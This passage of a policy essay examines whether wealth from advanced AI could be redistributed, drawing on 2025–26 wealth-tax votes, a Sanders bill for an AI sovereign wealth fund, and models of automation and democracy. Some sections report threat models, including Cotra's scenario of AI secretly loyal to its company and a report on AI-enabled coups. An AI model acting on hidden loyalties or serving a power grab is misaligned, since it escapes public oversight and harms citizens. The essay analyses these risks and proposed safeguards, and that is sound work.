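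Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every six months. A company three months ahead then has AI about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If research becomes ten times as fast, capability doubles every 18 days, and the same three-month lead makes the company's AI about 32 times as capable. The police and the army might then have to rely on that company's AI for protection against that same AI. According to Cotra, the company could exploit this by selling the government AI that is secretly loyal to the company, or by keeping its best models to itself and using them to invent weapons.

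The argument depends on research speeding up that much, rivals failing to copy the leader's methods, and the government not intervening. Linch, a reader who replied to Cotra, thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely, with the president controlling what the models are trained to value. In that case, the company's power would pass to one politician, who might not want to share the capital.

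### The case that they remain easy to coerce

The events of 2026 suggest that AI companies obey their home government. Although Anthropic had public support, good lawyers and a product that intelligence agencies wanted, it switched off its two best models within hours of an order it considered unfair. It fought the Pentagon in court, but a company can beat a state there only if the state respects its own judges. Anthropic's executives and many of its customers live in the United States. The East India Company had far more independence in the 1770s, and Parliament still overcame it.

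But these disputes were about how people use AI, and none of them transferred shares from one owner to another. Coercing a company is easier than levelling its owners' wealth. A government that shuts down an AI company destroys wealth and loses the service. To transfer the wealth, it has to win enough votes and keep the company running while the owners resist. China had complete command over its technology companies but never tried to transfer their owners' wealth.

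The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), called for governments to nationalise the AI companies and give their owners "$20 and bus fare". He expects that the companies may instead ask for public money. The East India Company's history suggests that the best time for a government to act would be when a company makes such a request. AI companies and their suppliers have committed vast sums to data centres, and some might need rescuing if investors lost confidence. A government could demand shares in return, as the United States did in 2008 when it took nearly 80% of the insurer AIG. But the US government sold those shares within about four years, because it had wanted to stabilise the financial system and had no plan to own an insurer.

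Only a few governments have the power to coerce the leading AI companies. Most people live in countries that have no such company and little influence over the supply of AI chips. Their governments can tax sales or seize a local data centre, but they can't reach profits, shares or models held elsewhere. Oil-producing countries could overcome foreign companies because the oil was in their own territory. In this respect, most countries after advanced AI would be closer to India under the East India Company, where Indian taxpayers eventually bought out the overseas shareholders.

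### If AI supplied the force itself

Today's AI companies sell software to armies and police forces, but human soldiers and police still carry out a government's orders against a company, and no AI company could stop them from entering a data centre. This would change if AI ran the drones, cyberattacks and surveillance that governments rely on. Whoever trained or updated the models could then withhold that force, or possibly direct it. Unlike the East India Company's army, which was months away from London, this force would already be part of the country's own military.

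The same technology could strengthen the state against owners, since a government with its own reliable machines would not need the consent of the companies or of its soldiers. Whether the state or the owners gain depends on who holds the access codes, who can inspect the machines' training and whether a second supplier exists. Automated armies also change what ordinary citizens can demand, whichever side controls them.

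Until then, two processes shift bargaining power in opposite directions. As Vernon's theory predicts, companies have more to lose from a hostile government as they sink more money into data centres. But armies and intelligence agencies are also building their work around a few companies' models, which gives the government more to lose from a hostile company. Once a model is part of a targeting system, the state can lose the bargaining power it had when the deal was made.

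Cotra proposes two rules to limit the danger. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally, so that none could keep a secret advantage. They would also have to train their models to obey the law over the company's orders, with internal controls to stop executives from secretly changing that training. She doubts the more obvious remedy of keeping several companies evenly matched, because a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. Both rules would need outside inspectors. A government could impose them far more easily on companies that still need its permits than on its army's only supplier.

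## Surveys, votes and bills on taxing large fortunes and AI companies

A government that can coerce AI companies still needs a reason to redistribute their owners' wealth. In a democracy, the obvious reason would be voter demand, and in polls in many countries, majorities say the rich should pay more tax. But proposals to tax large fortunes failed in France, Switzerland and California in 2025 and 2026, while several American states approved higher taxes on large incomes.

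### Experiments on inequality and automation

Learning more about inequality doesn't necessarily make people want the government to do more about it. Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and colleagues (2015) tested this in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* with an online survey of about 4,000 Americans. A randomly chosen group learned where their household ranked by income, how much more they might be earning if inequality hadn't grown since 1980, and how few families pay the estate tax. This made them much more likely to call inequality a very serious problem, but barely changed their views on most taxes and benefits.

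The estate tax was the exception. Support for it roughly doubled, presumably because many people had thought their own families might have to pay it. Low trust in government seems to partly explain the results for the other policies, since people can be upset about inequality and still doubt that politicians would spend the money well.

Baobao Zhang found a similar gap for automation in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019). In three survey experiments, Zhang told American workers about jobs that machines had replaced or might soon replace. The workers came to see automation as a bigger threat, but didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and gave different groups forecasts of human-level AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Even the 2026 forecast did little to raise support for retraining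 or a basic income.

Workers who fear machines may want something other than redistribution. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Aina Gallego, Alexander Kuo, Dulce Manzano and colleagues (2022) surveyed workers in Spain. Those who worried about technology were not noticeably more supportive of compensation, but they wanted the government to slow the technology down. The fear of AI that pollsters now find could therefore lead to demands for bans instead of shares. When Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,446 Americans in August 2025, 71% worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

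### Popular in polls, defeated in votes

The French economist Gabriel Zucman proposed that anyone with more than €100 million pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. Because this is a minimum, a person with €1 billion who already pays €5 million in other taxes would owe another €15 million. The tax would apply to about 1,800 households. In September 2025 the pollster Ifop, working for the Socialist Party, found 86% of French people in favour.

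The National Assembly had already passed the tax that February by 116 votes to 39, with most members absent and the far-right National Rally abstaining. The Senate, where the right has a majority, rejected it in June. When the left tried to add the tax to the budget on 31 October, the National Rally voted against it with the centre and the conservatives, and the proposal lost by 228 votes to 172. Many people who liked the tax had evidently voted for parties that opposed it. People choose a party for its whole programme, so a voter who cares most about immigration or pensions may elect a representative who votes against a tax the voter supports.

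Much of the French debate was about owners who were rich on paper but had little cash. The founders of the AI company Mistral became the standard example. Zucman replied that they could pay the tax in shares, which is also how the American bill described below would work.

On 30 November 2025, Swiss voters rejected a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs, with 78.3% of voters and every canton against it. The youth wing of the Social Democrats had proposed the tax to fund climate policy. Polls in the autumn had already put support at only about 30%. But the Swiss have lived with annual wealth taxes for generations, which suggests that voters objected more to the rate, or to the prospect of heirs having to sell family companies, than to taxing wealth itself.

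| Vote | Proposed tax | Result |
|---|---|---|
| French National Assembly, October 2025 | At least 2% a year on fortunes above €100 million | Rejected, 228 to 172 |
| Switzerland, November 2025 | 50% on inheritances above 50 million francs | Rejected, 78.3% to 21.7% |
| California, November 2026 | 5% once on fortunes above $1 billion | Rejected, 52.8% to 47.2% |
| California, November 2026 | Extension of higher rates on incomes above $371,000 | Approved |
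| Washington state, November 2026 | 9.9% on household income above $1 million | Approved |
| Colorado, November 2026 | Graduated income tax, with 8.4% above $1 million | Approved |

Polls overstate what will pass partly because they usually ask about a tax before anybody has campaigned against it. In 2022 Californians voted on an earlier Proposition 30, which would have raised taxes on incomes above $2 million to pay for electric cars and firefighting. The Public Policy Institute of California found 55% of likely voters in favour in September and 41% in October. CalMatters (2022) suggested one possible reason for the fall was that Governor Gavin Newsom had run many broadcast advertisements against the measure between the two polls. About 42% voted for it.

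Poll respondents can also agree with a general idea, while voters have to accept a specific tax rate, use for the money and set of sponsors. Anyone who dislikes one of these can vote no without losing anything they already have.

### California's billionaire tax

A union of Californian health workers, SEIU-UHW, wrote Proposition 40. It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of the roughly 200 Californians with more than $1 billion. Most of the money would have replaced federal health funding that the state expected to lose, and a tenth would have gone to education and food assistance. The tax applied to people who lived in California on 1 January 2026, so leaving later would not have exempted them. But the union had published its plan the previous autumn, and ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that Google's founders,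 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, were among those who started cutting their ties to the state before that date. Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay, and made a deal with his company, Meta, that would help him pay the tax without giving up his ownership stake.

The union said the tax would raise $100 billion, while an analysis by the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford, estimated $40 billion before subtracting the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay.

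Those losses matter because the state would collect the levy once but lose the income tax every year. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss of $1.6 billion a year would cancel out a single payment of $40 billion, and a loss of $4 billion a year would cancel out $100 billion. The argument about billionaires leaving was therefore coherent, but whether it was right depends on how many would have left because of the tax. Some had already left before the vote.

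Newsom tried to keep the measure off the ballot. In June the union offered to cut the rate from 5% to 2%, but his office said the tax was still fundamentally flawed. He then endorsed Proposition 42, a countermeasure that billionaires had put on the ballot. It bans the state from taxing people's financial assets in future.

Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). Brin alone gave over $100 million. By the count on 9 November, Proposition 40 had lost by 52.8% to 47.2%, and Proposition 42, which passed, was ahead by 51.6% to 48.4%. Legislators can't override Proposition 42 (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*), so only another ballot measure can undo it. The union says it will try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't find the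 money for health care. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, call Proposition 42 a new obstacle to wealth taxes because the union would have to persuade voters to reverse a recent decision.

On the same day, Californians voted to keep a higher income tax on people who earn over $371,000, with no end date.

### Money, mobility and a divided party

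The result was close enough that money could have decided it. The vote would have been a tie if 2.8% of all voters had switched from no to yes. Support for the 2022 measure fell by 14 points within weeks.

It also made sense for the billionaires to spend this much even if they doubted it would work. The $378 million was about 0.4% of the $100 billion that the union hoped to raise, so the billionaires as a group could expect to save more than they spent if it lowered the tax's chance of passing by even half a percentage point. They needed to lower it by about one point if the Hoover Institution's lower revenue estimate was right. Swedish employers faced a similar calculation when they campaigned against the wage-earner funds.

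But heavy spending doesn't always succeed in California. In 2022 rival campaigns over two sports betting measures spent more than half a billion dollars, and voters rejected both by wide margins. The Los Angeles Times' *Money for nothing and other tales of how California propositions fared* (2022) quoted a political scientist who concluded that "spending does not translate directly into votes". Those campaigns were trying to pass measures, and Elisabeth Gerber's book *The Populist Paradox* (1999) found that business groups are much better at blocking ballot measures than at passing them. The billionaires did get Proposition 42 passed despite this pattern, but only narrowly.

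Another explanation is that voters will tax the income of the rich but not their assets. Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026) read the results this way in *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*. The votes in Washington and Colorado seem to fit this explanation, but the 2022 defeat doesn't, because that measure taxed income. It lost even though its supporters, mainly the ride-hailing company Lyft, outspent its opponents.

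The 2022 and 2026 measures both split Democrats. Newsom and teachers' unions opposed both. In 2022, an election analyst told KQED that the strange alliances on each side had confused voters. In 2026, Planned Parenthood and the state's medical association campaigned against the tax, even though most of the revenue would have gone to health care. They worried about how the state would divide the money and what would happen to its budget if the rich left.

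This split probably mattered more than any special reluctance among voters to tax other people's assets. It also made the money more effective, since an advertisement showing a Democratic governor and a health charity opposing a tax is more persuasive than one showing a billionaire. Proposition 42 is weak evidence that Californians dislike taxing assets, because the same donors and governor backed it. The columnist Dan Walters sees the result as part of a long record of resistance to taxes (Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*), but PBS SoCal's *Why California’s Environmentally-Conscious, Tax-the-Rich Voters Killed Prop 30* notes that Californians had raised taxes on millionaires in 2004 and on top earners about a decade before the 2022 vote.

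The AP Voter Poll provides the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the theory that voters support whatever makes them richer. Almost nobody who voted would have paid the tax, yet only about half of voters from households with incomes under $100,000 supported it, and close to six in ten of those with higher incomes opposed it. Most voters under 30 supported the tax, while about seven in ten of those aged 65 or over opposed it. One opponent, an auto glass technician near Sacramento, told ABC News that he would like billionaires to have less money but didn't believe that taxing them out of existence would work.

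This doubt is partly specific to California. A billionaire can move to Nevada far more easily than abroad, as the Spanish experience with Madrid suggests, and Newsom says he would support a national minimum tax. A federal tax would remove his main argument. But it would have to pass Congress, and it is hard to imagine a more favourable electorate than California's in 2026. The political scientist Wesley Hussey told ABC News, "This was the time to pass something that was pretty lefty."

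### A bill to take half of the AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders, who campaigned for Proposition 40, has proposed a much larger transfer, only from AI companies. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026, would make each large AI company give half of its shares to a public wealth fund.

The companies would have to issue new shares for this, as in Meidner's Swedish plan, but the fund would own half of each company at once instead of after decades. In an example from American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a firm with 100 shares would create 100 more and give them to the Treasury.

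The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. A large model is one whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off their AI business, and only that part would pay. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would generally still owe the tax if its managers stayed in America or most of its shareholders remained the same, unless it did substantial business in its new country.

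The threshold is abrupt. A start-up worth $4 billion would owe nothing with receipts of $199 million, but its owners would lose $2 billion once receipts passed $200 million. The bill counts firms under common control as one company, so owners couldn't get under the threshold by splitting a business in two, but they would have good reason to delay sales or sell the company.

Sanders calls the tax one-time, but it would continue to apply to new shares. A company would have to issue one share to the fund for every share it later sold to an investor or gave to an employee. Suppose a company worth $200 billion, half of it already owned by the fund, raises $20 billion from new investors. The company is then worth $220 billion, and the fund's half $110 billion. The new investors hold the $20 billion they paid for, so the older private owners' stake has fallen from $100 billion to $90 billion. In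 effect, half of any money raised would pass from the older owners to the public, so companies would prefer to borrow.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would have to confirm them. They would vote the public's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. The directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this reduced profit. Because the fund would receive half of every class of shares, a founder who controlled 60% of the votes would be left with 30%. With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority of all votes, and could pass one with the support of a single small shareholder.

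Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the fund could not sell its shares. The bill's text states only that no payment from the fund may require a sale, which leaves the commissioners some room to sell for other reasons.

### Whether the fund could pay $1,000 each

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current prices, and that paying out 5% of this each year would give every American more than $1,000 (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,023 each for about 342 million people. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) wrongly gives this yearly sum as a monthly one. Monthly payments of that size would cost $4.1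 trillion a year and empty the fund in less than two years.

It is less clear where even $350 billion would come from. Sanders told reporters that it would come from the companies' dividends, but admitted that many AI firms make no profit. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay shareholders $700 billion in total. The companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. American shares typically pay dividends of a little over 1% of their price. At 1.2%, the fund would receive $84 billion, or about $250 per person.

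The $7 trillion value also assumes that share prices would stay the same after the bill passed. If investors expected the commissioners to put other goals ahead of profit and prices fell by 30%, a 5% payout would come to about $715 per person. Sanders wants the fund to be able to stop AI developments that could harm people, but every profitable project it stopped would reduce its income, so the commissioners would often have to choose between public control and money for the public.

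Even a transfer of $7 trillion would not by itself level American wealth. Suppose households own $180 trillion and the richest 1% have a third of it. If the top 1% bore 54% of the loss, which is their share of household stockholdings, their share of private wealth would fall from 33.3% to 32.5%. If they bore all of it, their share would fall to 30.6%. These figures leave out the part of the loss that foreign shareholders would bear. The fall of one to three percentage points would be no more than the post-war levies achieved in West Germany. The transfer would have a far greater effect on control, and if AI companies came to make up most of the economy, the public's half would grow with them.

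### The case for and against public ownership

The bill opens with a version of the compensatory argument, that AI gets its value from books, art, computer code and conversations produced by hundreds of millions of people, and that a few "oligarchs" took this work without permission or payment. Scheve and Stasavage had trouble finding a peacetime argument of this kind that would apply to technology companies. This one applies because almost anybody who has written something online can feel that the companies owe them. But it doesn't explain why the right share is half, and it fits makers of chips and robots much less well than makers of language models.

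Critics answer that the resource didn't belong to the public. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who points out that the Norwegian and Alaskan funds hold revenue from resources that their governments already owned or controlled. DeHaven also doubts that a government can be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns, because it buys from, taxes, investigates and may prosecute them. This worry applies to small stakes as well as large ones. If a safety rule would cut an AI company's value by $100 billion, a government that imposed it would lose $5 billion on a 5% stake and $50 billion on a 50% stake.

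The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that one shareholder with votes in every AI company could weaken competition among them. American law generally forbids the same person to be a director of two competing firms. The bill tells the commissioners not to coordinate rivals, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when the fund's representatives on every board have the same goals. It also expects companies to use their government directors to win contracts and keep out newcomers. These are serious problems, though Norway's fund owns shares in thousands of competing companies and has not caused them. However, its stakes are tiny and it mostly votes like any other investor, whereas Sanders wants a fund that holds large stakes and votes differently from other investors.

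Opponents would probably also dispute Congress's power to collect a tax in shares. Supporters at the LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Opponents could reply that taking half of a company, with half of its votes, is different from taking a product such as shells.

The bill, S. 4825, went to committee the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no progress since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

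### Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic

President Trump has shown more interest in public ownership than most Republicans before him. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, though only Congress can create one. His administration has since taken shares in more than a dozen companies in industries such as steel, chips and rare earths. In early June 2026 he said the government might also take stakes in AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026)). He described an arrangement "where the American public essentially becomes a partner". The Cato Institute (2026) blamed Trump's earlier deals for making Sanders's plan respectable.

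OpenAI had suggested a public wealth fund earlier that year that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. By July it was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was also suggesting that all the leading AI companies do the same (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

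If every company covered by Sanders's estimate gave 5% of its shares, the public would own $700 billion in shares. A 5% annual payout would come to about $100 per American, and ordinary dividends to about $25. Giving up 5% would barely change who owns or controls the companies, and they might benefit from the deal. Ethan Zuckerman, a scholar of technology and society, suggests they may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit (Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). A government that owns shares has more reason to rescue a failing company. Sanders's bill would prohibit using the fund for bailouts, but the reported talks with OpenAI came with no such public promise.

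Anthropic stayed out of the discussions about donating shares, according to Tech Times. Sanders's bill lists the company as a supporter of sovereign wealth funds because it included them in a 2025 paper exploring possible policies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put more weight on taxes in a June 2026 essay. He wrote that if AI permanently lowered the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support, which the government could fund by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, a form of universal basic capital. Roll Call notes that AI companies broadly support sharing the gains, but their proposals leave the present owners in control.

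By early December 2026 no leading AI company appeared to have handed over any shares. A voluntary gift requires that the company and the president both still want it, and a single company has little reason to give away 5% if its rivals give nothing. Altman's proposal that everyone should contribute would solve this problem for OpenAI but would probably need a law.

### If the jobs disappear

All of these experiments and votes took place while most adults could live on wages, savings or pensions. They are good evidence of how easily owners can defeat a wealth tax in such a society, but they provide little evidence of what people would want after losing work for good, because reading a forecast of unemployment for two minutes is very different from being unemployed.

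Evidence from people who did lose their jobs points to a larger effect. In *Explaining Social Policy Preferences* (2013), the political scientist Yotam Margalit followed the same Americans through the financial crisis that began in 2007. Losing a job greatly increased support for welfare spending, more so among Republicans than Democrats. The effect faded as people found work again, but it might last if automation kept them from doing so. However, Margalit's respondents wanted more welfare, and a basic income would meet that demand without changing who owns capital.

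Mass job loss could also strengthen the argument that beat Proposition 40. California depends heavily on income tax from its richest residents, so voters had reason to fear that schools and hospitals would lose funding if those residents left. A government that could no longer tax wages would depend even more on a few owners, and voters who lived on its payments would have more to lose if the owners moved. The government could still tax any data centres the owners left behind.

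The owners would also have more to spend on campaigns. The union's estimate implies that California's billionaires together had about $2 trillion, so the campaign against Proposition 40 cost them 0.02% of their wealth. If fortunes grew tenfold, the same fraction would be nearly $4 billion.

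## Models of political power when workers and soldiers are replaced

The votes in California, France and Switzerland mattered because governments there count votes and obey the result, which people with wealth and armies have not always allowed. Economists have modelled how much redistribution a majority would vote for, and why elites agreed to let majorities vote. Applied to full automation, the voting models predict much heavier taxes on owners, while the models of elites predict that owners would have less reason to accept elections.

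### What a voter without a job would want

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, wanted to explain why government had grown faster than the economy in most countries with elections. They used the kind of voting model described earlier, in which everyone pays the same tax rate and receives the same payment, and the middle voter chooses the rate. Those assumptions alone predict too much redistribution, because a majority with below-average incomes should vote to equalise incomes completely. In their model, redistribution is limited because people work less as the rate rises, and some stop working, so there is less income to tax.

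The middle voter's preferred tax rate t depends on two numbers. One is m, the ratio of average income to the middle voter's income. The other, η, is the percentage by which average income falls when the share of earnings that people keep falls by 1%. Leaving out any effect of the payments themselves on work, the rate is

t = (m − 1) / (m − 1 + mη)

If average income is 1.5 times the middle voter's and η is 0.5, that voter prefers a tax rate of 40%. If the average rises to five times the middle voter's income, the preferred rate rises to 62%. If machines also do most of the work, so that a tax barely reduces total income and η falls to 0.1, the preferred rate rises to 89%. A voter with no earnings wants the rate that raises the most money, which is 91% when η is 0.1.

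Full automation would push both numbers in the direction of high taxes. But Meltzer and Richard's model leaves out capital. Owners might respond to a tax by saving less or moving their money abroad, so η could stay well above zero, depending on the tax's design. Meltzer and Richard also noted that a pensioner with a lot of property has good reason to support taxes on wages and oppose taxes on property. Voters whose pension funds held shares in AI companies might have the same preferences.

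The data often contradict the model's main prediction, that more inequality leads to more redistribution, as Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017) note in *Inequality and the Size of Government*. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, found little support for the model in American states between 1979 and 1991. *On the Size of U.S. Government* is more favourable. It adds saving to the model, fits it to postwar American incomes and wealth, and predicts transfers close to the actual ones. This is an easier test than predicting which places will redistribute more. The model probably predicts what voters would gain from better than it predicts what governments will do.

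### Why elites agreed to elections

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) starts with a rich elite that holds power and a poor majority that can't vote but can revolt. The poor lose some income if they revolt, so they are tempted to do so mainly in bad times, such as a recession, when they have less to lose. The elite would lose everything in a revolution, so it will give up a lot to prevent one.

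The poor have little reason to believe the elite's promises to share its income. Suppose a revolt is possible in one year out of ten, and the elite hands over 20 units of income in each of those years, an average of 2 a year. If the poor would settle for 5 a year but not for 2, they will revolt. The elite would promise 5 every year, but it would have no reason to keep paying once the danger had passed. Giving people the vote solves this problem because the poor then set the tax rate even in years when a revolt isn't possible.

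This implies that an elite facing frequent crises can avoid democracy, because it has to keep paying anyway, which makes its promises more believable. Elections result from threats that are serious but rare.

The elite can also repress. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, its members compare the yearly cost of an army with the taxes they would pay under democracy, and choose the army if it is cheaper. Very unequal societies tend to end up repressive, because democracy would cost the rich so much. Fairly equal societies can prevent revolt with modest transfers. Most societies that become democratic have a level of inequality between these two.

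History gives the theory some support. Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British vote in 1832, reportedly said he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues studied that reform and democratic transitions in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. They found that credible threats of revolution systematically led to reform.

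von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on automation and democracy, doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. Countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence, because crowds and strikes have brought down governments without many guns. The review puts more weight on rulers' need for willing soldiers and educated workers. For the effect of AI, the disagreement matters less than it might seem, because automation would weaken all of these reasons for sharing power.

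### A worked example

Suppose that owners have wealth of 100 and citizens demand 20 of it. The owners can concede, repress or do nothing. A successful revolt would cost them 80. These numbers are invented and only illustrate how the comparison works.

If the owners do nothing, the chance of a successful revolt is 40%, so they expect to lose 32. Repression costs 15 for soldiers and police and another 10 in output lost to strikes. Soldiers may also refuse to fire, which leaves a 10% chance of a successful revolt and adds an expected loss of 8, for a total of 33. Conceding is therefore the cheapest choice.

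When AI takes over the work, strikes no longer cost the owners anything. Workers who can't stop production are also less likely to win a revolt, so the chance of revolt falls to 30% if the owners do nothing. When machines then replace the soldiers, force costs 3 instead of 15, and the chance of revolt under repression falls to 1% because machines don't change sides.

| | Concede | Repress | Do nothing |
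|---|---|---|---|
| Owners need workers and soldiers | 20 | 15 + 10 + 8 = 33 | 32 |
| AI makes strikes harmless | 20 | 15 + 0 + 8 = 23 | 24 |
| AI also replaces soldiers | 20 | 3 + 0 + 0.8 = 3.8 | 24 |

The most the owners would concede is the cost of their cheapest alternative, which falls from 32 to 23 when workers lose the power to strike and then to 3.8 when soldiers are replaced. With these numbers, losing the power to strike doesn't change the owners' choice by itself, though it would if citizens had asked for 25. Replacing soldiers makes the larger difference because it removes most of both the cost and the risk of repression.

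Mutinies have decided revolutions. In February 1917, the Tsar's garrison in Petrograd mutinied after being ordered to shoot demonstrators, and the monarchy fell within days. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that military AI could let a small group rule by force "without needing the cooperation of citizen soldiers".

The example considers only self-interest. It treats all owners as one person and assumes that their machines work and obey them. Owners who disagreed with each other, or feared that a rival controlled the machines, might prefer a settlement with voters.

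### Growth makes concessions cheap

Advanced AI could also help citizens by making the economy far larger. A transfer that takes 20% of output would take only 2% if output grew tenfold and the transfer stayed the same size. Americans already give about 2% of GDP to charity every year without being threatened, although only part of the money goes to the poor.

Two recent works rely on this effect. The essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that in a rich enough future, a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity might let even the poor live like kings. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) supports Tabarrok's arithmetic with a formal model in which the workers who gain from AI could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. The model assumes that people work the same amount whatever the tax, so it understates the cost of redistribution.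 It also shows only that the winners could afford to pay, and they might refuse.

Growth doesn't necessarily make conceding cheaper than repression, either. Suppose the owners' wealth in the example grows to 1,000 and a revolt would cost them 800. If the machines that keep order still cost 3, repression costs 11 including the remaining risk, which is less than the 20 that citizens want. If the cost of keeping order grows with the amount of property to protect, repression costs 38, and the owners do better to concede. Nobody knows whether the cost would stay low because software is cheap to copy, or rise because a larger economy has more places to guard.

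A transfer of fixed size also relieves poverty without levelling wealth. If citizens instead insisted on a fifth of the larger economy, the owners would have to give up 200, the same share of their wealth as before.

### The argument that democracy would not last

The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2021 that automation would probably undermine democracy. As Trammell and Patel describe the argument, industrialisation spread economic power among masses of workers who could easily organise, and when AI takes away their economic power, they will lose political power too. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) gives a related reason why labour has been such an equalising source of income. Nobody can accumulate brains as they can accumulate capital, so every person has roughly one worker's labour to sell or withhold.

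The economist Erik Brynjolfsson hopes to preserve that power. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson 2022) argues that people remain indispensable when AI helps them do new things, and can then insist on a share of what they produce. If AI imitates them instead, they become dependent on whoever controls it. Brynjolfsson thinks that engineers, executives and governments currently have too much incentive to build AI that imitates people. Trammell and Patel call it hopeless to try to keep labour necessary permanently, because once machines could replace people, rising wages would make replacing them ever more profitable. They are probably right about the long run, but even a few decades' delay could matter if it gave citizens time to secure other kinds of power.

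Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine warned of an "intelligence curse" in a 2025 series of essays. Governments invest in schools and hospitals partly because productive citizens pay taxes. If most revenue came from AI, governments would have less reason to look after people, just as rulers with oil revenue may neglect their people.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower loss of control that could happen without anyone intending harm. One of its authors summarised the argument in a reply to Trammell and Patel. Citizens control the state through elections, but also because people do its thinking, staff its police and army, and can revolt. AI would weaken these other sources of control at roughly the same time as it replaced workers, leaving little to back up elections.

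The report *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson and co-authors, considers a sudden seizure of power instead. Today even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out policy, and these people can stop them if enough refuse. Advanced AI could do that work without refusing. The report identifies heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the people most likely to attempt such a coup, and warns that one could happen even in an established democracy.

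It matters which of these people succeeds. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the rich and the rulers as one group and explicitly leave out dictatorships that act against the rich. A president who seized power with loyal machines might confiscate AI companies, as some Latin American military rulers confiscated land. The richest people's share of private wealth would fall, but control of capital would become more concentrated.

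Estimates of democracy's chances of survival are mostly guesswork. Von Knebel notes that democracy has been rare in history, and cites a study in which only a fifth of democracies that had begun to slide towards autocracy avoided a complete breakdown. Most breakdowns have happened in younger or poorer democracies, so the danger is probably lower in countries such as the United States or Germany. But every rich democracy so far has needed its citizens' labour.

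### What owners would choose to protect their profits

Owners might support redistribution because they need customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models a society in which the owners of mass-production technology, the "oligarchs", decide policy. In the model, AI replaces all skilled workers, so the middle class disappears, and with it the market for everything except basic goods.

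In the model, everybody buys products in the same order, starting with the most necessary. Suppose each product sells for 10 and costs 4 to make, and that people earn 100 from the simple labour that AI hasn't replaced. Without redistribution, they buy the first ten products. The owner who makes the eighth product wants no tax, because everyone already buys it. The owner who makes the twentieth has no customers, and would like a tax on all oligarchs' profits that is just high enough for people to afford that product. By Saint-Paul's formula, this tax is 83%, and it pays for a basic income of 100. The owner of the twentieth product then keeps 1 of the 6 profit on each customer, instead of earning nothing.

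So if the twentieth owner decides policy, people get a generous basic income. That owner favours this because others pay most of the tax, but the oligarchs as a group lose, since their combined profits fall from 60 to 20 for each member of the public. If influence instead goes to whoever offers politicians the most money, Saint-Paul finds that the makers of necessities outbid the others and redistribution falls to zero.

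The oligarchs may also decide to block AI. An owner who needs middle-class customers might block it if the state can't collect enough tax to pay for a basic income. Makers of necessities might do so if they expect public pressure to force high taxes on them once AI arrives.

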